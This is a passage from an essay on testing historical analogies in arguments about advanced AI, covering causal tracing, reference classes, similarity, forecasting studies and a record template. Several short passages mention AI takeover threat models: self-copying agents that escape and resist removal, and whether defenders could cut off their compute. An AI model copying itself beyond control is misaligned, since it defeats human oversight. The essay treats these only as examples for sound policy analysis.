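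More detail would not necessarily help. Records from a single case can show that each event in a chain took place, but Wang points out that showing that one event caused the next is much harder. A study of the Second Chechen War established that foreign insurgents arrived, that schools and training camps followed, and that the rebels then turned to tactics such as suicide bombing. The philosopher Rosa Runhardt objected that this sequence doesn't show that the camps led to the bombings. She recommends comparing the war with sufficiently similar conflicts that foreign insurgents didn't join. But two historians who disagree about relevance may also disagree about which conflicts are similar enough to compare.

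Wang offers a partial solution. Different causes can produce the same general outcome, but they usually leave different details behind. If fear of retaliation kept American leaders from using the bomb, we would expect them to have been readier to use it against enemies that could not retaliate. If the taboo stopped them, we would expect them to have ruled it out even against those enemies, and to have given moral reasons in private. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none, which fits the taboo. But North Vietnam was allied with the Soviet Union, so American restraint also fits fear of retaliation. Distinguishing the two causes therefore requires a further assumption about whether American leaders expected a Soviet response.

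Historians also start with different expectations. According to *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, a conclusion about one case depends on what was likely beforehand as well as on the evidence from the case. Suppose two historians agree that the contents of a newly opened archive are three times as likely if the taboo was decisive as if fear was. One of them thought the two explanations equally likely, so she should now give the taboo a probability of 75%. The other had given the taboo only 10%, so his odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, and he should now give it 25%.

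More archival evidence would bring the two historians closer together, and so would patterns from other cases. If leaders have often chosen not to use other terrible weapons when nobody could retaliate, the second historian has a reason to raise his 10% estimate.

### Uranium or "scarce input"?

Two people who agree about what caused an outcome can still describe the cause differently, and the wording can affect whether AI has a counterpart. A tester could accurately describe what bomb-makers need as "uranium", "a scarce input" or "something that people need for the job". AI has no counterpart to the first, because nobody needs uranium to train a model. Advanced chips match the second description, and ordinary office equipment matches the third.

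The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respects. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog essay on scientific classification, quotes his opening words, "Similarity, I submit, is insidious." Goodman gives the example of luggage at an airport. A spectator may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about destination and owner, so which bags are most alike depends on whose purpose we choose.

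Counting shared properties still requires a judgement about which properties are relevant. If every possible group of uranium, a chip and a teapot counts as a property, uranium and the chip share two properties, because both belong to the group "uranium and chip" and to the group of all three. Uranium and the teapot also share two. With *n* things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar unless someone excludes some of the groups as artificial.

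The psychologist Amos Tversky answered the charge that similarity is hopelessly vague by giving it an exact definition. His measure adds up the features that two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has, with a weight for each part. But people have to list the features and set the weights, and Evolving Thoughts concludes that the result contains nothing they did not put in. A tester who uses the measure still has to decide whether to write "uranium" or "scarce input".

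Courts face this problem regularly. In 1932, the House of Lords held a maker of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a later court applied the decision to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a worker injured by a defective crane. A rule about makers of drinks would have been too narrow to cover the lift, while a rule about makers of dangerous things would have covered the crane as well. The Lords' reason for the decision set a scope between the two, because it rested on the maker being able to foresee the harm and the customer having no chance to examine the product first. The crane worker had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

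Historical events don't come with a judge's stated reason for the outcome, but a tester can check a description of the relevant feature against other cases. "Scarce input" is too broad because it also covers cocaine, which governments have failed to control even though most of the world's coca grows in three South American countries. "Uranium" is too narrow because governments controlled plutonium in much the same way. "An input that only large, specialised facilities can make" excludes coca, which farmers need only a hillside to grow, but still covers enriched uranium and chips.

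A description is generally too wide if it covers cases that turned out the opposite way, and too narrow if it leaves out cases that turned out the same way for the same reason. Two testers who try their wording on the same five or six cases will often arrive at similar descriptions. They may still disagree if they can't find enough cases, or if each explains away the cases that don't fit.

### Elements that are still forecasts

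John Maynard Keynes used the term "neutral analogy" for properties of the known case that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. For many analogies, we can find out whether some of these properties have a counterpart by looking, as Ben can by checking his garden for frost. But nobody can inspect an AI system that doesn't exist.

Testers can agree about every cause and still disagree here, because the test leaves them to decide how much support a forecast needs. Suppose that an argument depends on three forecasts and that Clara and David both give each of them an 80% chance. Clara thinks 80% is good support and records three passes. David asks how likely it is that all three come true. If they are independent, the answer is

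0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%,

and he records the test as undecided. The true figure could be as high as 80% if the forecasts always succeed or fail together, or as low as 40% if no two of them ever fail at once. Testers can avoid this disagreement by agreeing beforehand how probable the forecasts must be together.

If two people disagree about a forecast, they can make it a condition of the conclusion. In the argument from chips, for example, both can accept that governments can limit who trains the best models if training continues to require so many chips, even if they disagree about whether it will. They can also choose an early sign to watch. Someone who thinks chips will soon stop mattering can predict how many the best model of 2028 will need, and both can check the prediction that year. This doesn't work for a forecast whose first clear sign would be the disaster itself.

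### Which past case?

Two testers who make no mistakes may still end up with different expectations about AI if one starts from nuclear weapons and the other from introduced species. Asking how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases, seems fairer than relying on a single case, but someone still has to choose the class.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with a well-known puzzle. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% if we count him as a former Scout and 33% if we count him as a Canadian. Canadian former Scouts would be the best group to look at, but Alfred is the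 only one.

Advanced AI is in Alfred's position. It is a dangerous technology, a commercial product and perhaps a rival more capable than the people it meets, and nothing else belongs to all three classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem, which people often attribute only to the definition of probability as a frequency, also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He proposes that every probability is relative to some condition. The three figures for Alfred then don't contradict each other, because they use different conditions, such as "given that he is Canadian" and "given that he was a Scout". But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which figure to act on.

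Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two computer models predict which hospital patients will be readmitted within twelve weeks, and they disagree about 500 patients. One gives these patients a 20% chance on average and the other gives them 60%. If 300 of the 500 are readmitted, the first model was wrong about this group, and its designers can correct it. Researchers can repeat this wherever two models disagree until large disagreements are rare.

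The method needs many cases, and the arrival of advanced AI is a single case. But parts of the question recur. Smugglers try to evade export controls every year, and states regularly sign treaties that they may or may not keep. If two forecasters disagree about AI because one trusts treaties more than the other, they can compare how well each has predicted whether states would keep their treaties.

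Knowing how an outcome comes about can also help a tester choose the class of past cases. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman once handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, as Franklin was, and few of its members were. But every attendant wore a uniform as part of the job, and Franklin did not, so the woman would have guessed correctly if she had gone by clothing. Similarly, a tester who knows why controls on a technology succeed can pick past cases by that cause rather than by how frightening the technology was.

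Cases can also resemble each other without all sharing a cause. Goodman imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one red and yellow. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A class of "technologies that governments controlled" might be like this. One success might have depended on a scarce material and a treaty, another on a treaty and cheap substitutes, and a third on a scarce material and cheap substitutes. The class would have a success rate, but there would be no single cause behind all the successes that a tester could look for in AI.

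### Is the analogue still needed?

The difficulty of finding causes leads to a dilemma in which the analogy seems to contribute nothing. If we know which elements determine the outcome and that AI has them, we can predict the outcome without the past case. If we don't know which elements determine it, we can't complete the test.

Some arguments are no weaker if we accept the first half. Indian officials said that banning *The Satanic Verses* would stop people from misusing the book. Salman Rushdie compared the ban to jailing an innocent person to protect them from muggers. According to Johnson (1989), in *Analogical Arguings and Explainings*, Rushdie used the comparison only to present a general premise, that possible misuse by others is not enough to justify locking something away. On this reading, we can assess his argument without testing how closely a novel resembles a person.

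The dilemma is harder to avoid in arguments about causes. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) discusses this version of it, known as the extrapolator's circle. Suppose that smaller classes raised marks in one town because teachers had more time for each pupil. To find out whether the same would happen in a second town, we could check whether smaller classes give teachers more time there and whether the extra time raises marks. But if both are true, we already know that smaller classes raise marks in the second town, without needing the evidence from the first.

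The best reply is that people can know part of a mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a method for this called comparative process tracing. *Models and mechanisms* applies it to animal experiments, where researchers have to judge whether an animal is a suitable model for humans from limited information about humans. In Steel's method, they work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare the two species at a late stage that any effect has to pass through.

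Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that certain moulds produce. It causes cancer in several animal species, but to very different degrees, because the species break it down differently. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. With his method, researchers don't have to trace every chemical step in the human body. If the animal and the human match at the late stage, differences at earlier stages matter much less. The animal evidence then adds something that the incomplete human evidence could not supply.

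An AI case may have a late stage of this kind. Self-copying agents would need computers to run on no matter how they got loose, so a tester who can't foresee how they would escape can still study whether defenders could cut off those computers.

Khosrowi finds two relevant limits to the method. The first is that it works best when the suspected effect has already occurred. For example, people had eaten aflatoxin and fallen ill before anyone asked why. When a government wants to predict a new policy's effects, the late stage hasn't happened yet where the policy will apply, so nobody can compare it. Forecasts about advanced AI are predictions of this kind. Researchers can observe late stages in today's systems, but they have to argue that future systems will be similar.

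The other limit is that an element can be present in both cases and work differently in each. In a simplified version of Khosrowi's equation,

effect = *b* + *gW*,

Suppose an extra term of schooling directly raises a pupil's marks by *b* = 2 points, and each weekly hour of extra lessons adds *g* = 0.5 points. Pupils who have *W* = 4 hours of extra lessons a week then gain 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 points. In another town pupils have only two hours, so we would predict a gain of 3 points. But suppose classmates there mock anyone who needs extra lessons, so that *g* is −0.5. The gain is then only 1 point. The prediction is 2 points too high, even though every element in the first town has a counterpart in the second.

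The reply from partial knowledge therefore shows that the dilemma doesn't rule out all analogies. The reply supports some conclusions about AI systems that people can already observe, but for systems that don't exist yet, it mainly shows a tester what to watch. Khosrowi suggests that economists in a similar position should use qualitative evidence as well as statistics. For AI, that might include interviews with the people who would have to enforce a rule, since they may know, for example, that inspectors in their country take bribes.

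### "But AI is different"

People who draw reassurance from history often hear that AI is different. If they point out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, critics reply that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas a superintelligent system would be more capable and more alien. Critics also reply to the point that AI progress depends on how fast companies can build data centres, saying that a more capable system would find a way round the bottleneck.

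An objection from 2026 is that this answer protects a belief from evidence. No past sample includes a superintelligence, so no past frequency applies to it. Any obstacle seems to vanish if the system is intelligent enough. And because nobody has described the system in detail, people can always say it differs from the past case in whatever way supports their argument. According to the objection, this may explain why well-informed people who share the same facts put the risk from AI at anything from 1% to 50%. Another part of the objection is that events that happened only once are hard to explain. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should expect people to do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system from general principles.

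The reply was that some questions about AI need conceptual analysis because no better method exists. The history of other technologies is a good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But electricity, television and the internet didn't take over all mental work, and it would be strange to conclude from this that AI can't, since it is much clearer how AI could. According to the reply, conceptual analysis easily goes wrong, but there is no good alternative for judging whether powerful AI would leave humans without control.

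The objection is right about differences that nobody spells out. "AI is more powerful" can't count as a critical disanalogy until somebody specifies which cause of the past outcome it blocks. A more specific difference is that a guard can lock up a rebel, but a program may have left copies elsewhere. Those copies would keep confinement from working, and researchers can investigate how easily programs leave them. Anyone who says that AI is different should also be able to say what observation would change their mind.

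Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Evidence can't refute someone who dismisses every difference as irrelevant, any more than it can refute someone who treats them all as decisive. The claim that philosophical arguments predict the world badly also depends on a reference class, because someone has to choose which past arguments resemble the ones about AI. The reply is right that history can't answer every question, but a conceptual argument about control still relies on claims about what AI systems will do, and those claims need evidence whenever it is available.

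### Undecided is not failed

An undecided argument may only need more evidence, unlike a failed one, which has to change. The warning about self-copying agents is undecided, and it could pass as worded if researchers found that such agents survive determined attempts to remove them. The argument from mutual sabotage failed, so its defenders would have to change its conclusion or show that the finding against it is wrong.

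The result isn't automatically undecided when two testers reach opposite verdicts. If it were, anyone could rescue a bad argument by calling the missing element irrelevant, or block a good one by calling a harmless difference critical. Clara has to give evidence that copying made no difference to the explosive, and David has to give evidence that it did. Police files might show that thieves stole a few crates and gave up because they couldn't make more, which would support David. The joint result is undecided only if neither can show that the other's selection is unreasonable.

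The test measures how well one analogy supports a conclusion, so an undecided result also doesn't mean the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true. Other evidence may make the conclusion nearly certain or very unlikely.

An analogy can justify an investigation even when its relevance is unsettled, as Franklin's comparison of lightning with laboratory electricity justified an experiment. But governments often can't wait for experiments. Whether they should act on a warning based on such an analogy depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how bad the outcome would be. Rehearsing how to shut down a group of runaway agents is a small burden. A ban on publishing model weights would be a much larger one, so a government should ask for stronger evidence before imposing it.

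## Check the test and record its result

Advanced AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can compare the result of testing an AI analogy with what actually happened. But psychologists and forecasters have studied how people use analogies on other problems, and the mistakes they found suggest what a tester should check.

### People overlook useful cases

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Some students first read about a general who can't send his whole army down one road to a fortress because a large force would set off mines, so he sends small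 groups down many roads at once.

In one experiment, 76% of the 47 students who read the story and heard that it might help found at least part of the solution, compared with 8% of the 50 who read nothing. In another experiment, students memorised the story along with two unrelated ones. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved the puzzle. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, although they remembered the story just as well. Across the whole series, according to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people find the solution with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint.

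*Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) replicated the effect of the hint. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people stuck on a puzzle sometimes use, without being told to, a clue they come across later.

These results are a reason to ask several people for analogues, and to search lists. They are weaker evidence of whether an analogue for advanced AI is any good, because the experimenters chose a story they knew would fit. An unsuitable story can mislead. When students first had to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups down the same road one after another. Ten of those 24 then suggested giving the rays in instalments, which would not work, compared with 3 of the other 21. Even with the suitable story, students thought of fewer other ideas (1.17 on average, against 2.12 without a story), which matters more when nobody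 knows the right answer.

### Irrelevant details change recommendations

Gilovich, in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches to rate invented football players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another study, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis. Irrelevant similarities between the crisis and historical cases influenced their recommendations.

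This evidence bears on AI more directly than the ray puzzle, because the crisis was invented and had no known right answer. The groups were small, though, and the study doesn't show whether people who must write down the causes of the past outcome would make the same mistake. The mistake may be common. Gentner and Forbus note that memory often brings up cases with surface similarities, and E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says that people who learn from history often take its most striking features for the important ones.

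Governments rely on analogies too. Yuen Foong Khong's book *Analogies at War* examines the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam and the cases officials had in mind, including Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, report his conclusion that most of the early decisions in the war were based on forecasts derived from analogies. Because Khong's work is a historical study rather than an experiment, it can't establish whether officials would have decided differently without the Korean War as a precedent. It shows that analogies matter in real decisions, but since Vietnam resembled other wars, it doesn't show how well officials would judge a technology with no close precedent.

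### Do structured analogies give better forecasts?

Green and Armstrong sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, and asked how each would end. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Some experts picked an outcome from a list. Others described as many similar cases as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and said which outcome on the list it implied. The researchers then used the outcome implied by the highest-rated case as the forecast.

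| Basis of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| One analogy only | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The percentages are averages across the eight conflicts. Structured analogies did better in seven of them, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Without the dam dispute, where the gap was widest, the advantage over unaided judgement shrinks from about 14 points to about 10. The researchers also didn't assign experts to methods at random, and those who could think of several analogies may have known more.

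Following the analogies consistently also seems to have helped. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted the analogies they had listed. Of those forecasts, 25% were correct, while the researchers' rule would have been right in 45% of the cases.

The 46% can't be used as the accuracy of an AI test, because strikes and takeovers happen often enough that experts could know several closely similar cases for each conflict, while advanced AI has none. The experts also rated overall similarity and didn't have to trace causes, so the study supports using some structure but doesn't test structure-mapping. The finding most likely to carry over is that a single case helps little. Experts who thought of one analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 34% for those who tried but could think of none.

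### AI forecasters that trust the past too much

AI agents can have these habits too. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a 2026 blog post, describes agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that relied too heavily on historical patterns. In 2025 the Council of the European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months. One agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between mid-October and the end of the year, but none came. The earlier amendments had been leading up to an October deadline, and a comprehensive package in September had dealt with it. The agent had noted both the package and the deadline, but it decided that a pause would contradict "established patterns".

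In another example, an agent gave a 25% chance that 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout had not been that high since 2001. About 2.2 million voted.

FutureSearch sells a forecasting service, and its writer chose the three examples. The post shows that such failures happen but gives no error rate, although the writer says he sees this mistake more often than its opposite. Newer models may also behave differently. All three questions had a run of recent precedents, which advanced AI lacks. The sanctions example is still a useful warning, because the agent found the disanalogy but didn't ask whether it was critical.

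People may err in the other direction. According to *Prototypical prospection*, a psychology paper, they often see the future as relatively unconstrained by base rates and past events. A person and an AI agent might therefore catch each other's mistakes, but running the same agent twice is a poor check. When FutureSearch reran the sanctions question, the agent answered 95% again.

### Fix the causes before describing AI

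A tester who already has AI in mind can choose causes to suit the result they want. Someone who wants the nuclear comparison to succeed, and knows how easily people copy AI models, may leave "a design can't replace the material" off the list of causes. Before starting on AI, the tester should therefore finish the analogue's column, including the determining elements, their exact wording and the evidence for each, and save a dated copy.

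The tester may change the list of causes later, but only because of evidence about the analogue, such as documents from a newly opened archive. The lack of an AI counterpart is not a reason to delete a cause. The record should keep the old version of the list beside the new one.

Knowing how a case ended also changes which of its details seem relevant, and people mostly don't notice this. To check for this effect, the tester can give a colleague the determining elements without the ending and ask what probably happened next. If the colleague can't tell, the list of elements may be missing a cause. This only works if the colleague doesn't recognise the case, which is hard to ensure with something as famous as the atomic bomb. Green and Armstrong had the same problem and discarded the answers of experts who recognised a disguised conflict.

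### Have two people map the cases separately

Two sensible people can produce different mappings that are both consistent. For *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), Spellman and Holyoak surveyed students in Los Angeles in the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and to find counterparts in the Second World War for President Bush and several countries. The main analysis covers the 42 of 122 students who gave usable answers and knew the basic history.

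Of these 42 students, 21 paired Bush with Roosevelt and the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s. Another 13 paired Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The remaining eight mixed the two patterns. Although 34 students were consistent, two chosen at random from the 42 would have given the same pair of answers only about 35% of the time.

An early pairing also affects later ones. Among students who had not already paired Britain with the United States, 8 of the 16 who found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. None of the 7 who had already used Britain chose it again. A tester who sees a colleague's first pairing may therefore reproduce the rest of the table, and their agreement would show very little. The two should work separately from the same list of elements and compare answers only after saving them. Discussion beforehand may not help much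 anyway. In Green and Armstrong's study, experts who discussed their analogies with others were right 42% of the time and those who worked alone 44%, although the first group took longer and claimed more experience.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, allows for the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

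κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Clara and David, who disagreed about licensing an AI model in the same way as an explosive, each judged six elements:

| | David: relevant | David: irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara: relevant** | 3 | 0 |
| **Clara: irrelevant** | 1 | 2 |

They agree on five of the six, so *p*ₒ = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Clara calls 3/6 of the elements relevant and David calls 4/6 relevant. By chance they would both say "relevant" for 3/6 × 4/6 = 1/3 of the elements, and both say "irrelevant" for 3/6 × 2/6 = 1/6, so *p*ₑ = 1/2. Then

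κ = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.67.

On a common scale, this counts as "substantial" agreement. But Clara and David reached opposite verdicts, because the one element they disagree about is copying. Kappa gives every element the same weight, so the record must also name the elements in dispute. Kappa is also unstable with so few elements. It would have dropped to 0.33 if David had also called the sixth element relevant.

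Kappa is most useful for identifying high agreement that is no better than chance. Suppose two testers each call 2 of 20 elements relevant, but choose different ones. They still agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%, because both call the other 16 irrelevant. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ −0.11.

High agreement between testers doesn't show that they are right. Two people who learned their history from the same book will share its mistakes, so the second tester should preferably be someone who doubts the conclusion.

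### Run the opposite case and reverse the doubtful judgements

The same table should also include a case with the opposite outcome. Clara and David could use commercial software. Its makers required users to have a licence, as the explosives law did, but unlicensed copies spread widely. Anyone with a disk could copy the software, which supports David. But no inspector visited every user, so Clara can attribute the spread to that instead. The comparison narrows their disagreement to two causes but doesn't settle it.

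If both analogues pass and their conclusions contradict each other, at least one list of causes is incomplete. This applies only to conclusions about what will happen, because two conclusions about what may happen can both be true.

Looking for more cases can change a forecast substantially. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an experienced curriculum designer, about similar teams. The designer recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team's own project took eight years.

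Next, the tester identifies the relevance judgements that a reasonable opponent could reject and works out the verdict for every combination of keeping or reversing them. Three such judgements give 2³ = 8 combinations, which take a few minutes to check once the table exists.

An opponent of the argument from chips could say that few states have the bomb mainly because few wanted it. That lack of interest would have no counterpart in AI, since many companies want to train leading models. But six of the seven treaty members that Baker lists as having pursued the bomb never got it, and lack of interest can't explain those six. The narrow conclusion about who can train the best models therefore still stands, though with a little less support than before, because threats and air strikes also held some of these states back.

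### Date every entry about AI

An entry such as "models struggle with identity checks" was reasonable in 2025 but may be false a year later. Each entry about AI therefore needs the name of the system and the date of the observation, which can be many months before the date of the publication that reports it. For a forecast, the tester records when they made it and when somebody could check it.

The analogue needs a date too, because its outcome may not be final. Green and Armstrong describe how the United States Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the British port of Milford Haven. Two critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

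### The record

The record should fit on one page, with the full table attached. This one covers the minister's argument from the explosive:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Criminals will hardly ever get hold of the AI model. |
| Analogue | A licensed explosive, 1950 to 1980. Criminals hardly ever got any. |
| Opposite case | Commercial software. Unlicensed copies spread widely. |
| Determining elements | Few makers, licences and inspections (both testers). No copying (David only). Fixed on 1 October 2026, before either tester described the model. |
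| Counterparts | Two makers, observed in October 2026. Licences and inspections, both forecasts until the bill passes. |
| Possible critical disanalogy | Anyone who has the file can copy it, observed in October 2026. |
| Agreement | Five of six elements, κ = 0.67. The testers disagree about copying. |
| Doubtful judgement | The argument passes if copying is irrelevant and fails if it is relevant. |
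| Verdict | Undecided |
| What would settle it | Police files showing whether thieves gave up because they couldn't make more of the explosive. |
| Next review | When the bill passes, or in April 2027 if that comes sooner. |

There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When to give it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | Every step passes with the conclusion as first worded. | Anna's warning, if Ben's seedlings are just as tender and have no cover, and frost is certain |
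| Transfers in weaker form | The original wording doesn't pass, but a narrower or more cautious one does. | Controlling chips to limit who trains the most capable models |
| Fails | At least one step fails, and no weaker wording that anyone would want passes. | Mutual sabotage as a way to prevent any bid for dominance |
| Undecided | No step clearly fails, but at least one remains open. | The warning that people may be unable to remove self-copying agents |

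If the test supports only a weaker conclusion, the record has to state that conclusion in full, or people will repeat the verdict with the original wording. A verdict of "transfers" is provisional when the conclusion is about the future, because it rests on what the testers knew on the recorded date.

### Signs of a badly run test

Someone who receives a finished test without having watched the work can look for these signs:

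- Every row matches. Two real cases always differ somewhere, so the tester has probably left the awkward elements out.
- The conclusion is vaguer than the one people are arguing about, or its wording changed after the table was complete and the record doesn't say so.
- Several rows depend on verbs such as "affects" or "involves".
- One group in the AI column plays two parts, as humans did in the argument from rabbits.
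- The only evidence that AI has a certain feature is that the past case had it.
- Forecasts about AI are in the present tense and have no date.
- All the past cases ended in the same way.
- The two testers agree about everything, and one of them wrote the list after talking to the other.
- A long list of harmless similarities outvotes one missing cause.
- The tester offers confidence in place of evidence. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a notice from a society of operations researchers, describes a study in which experts forecast conflicts by unaided judgement. Their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and their 35 low-confidence ones 41%.
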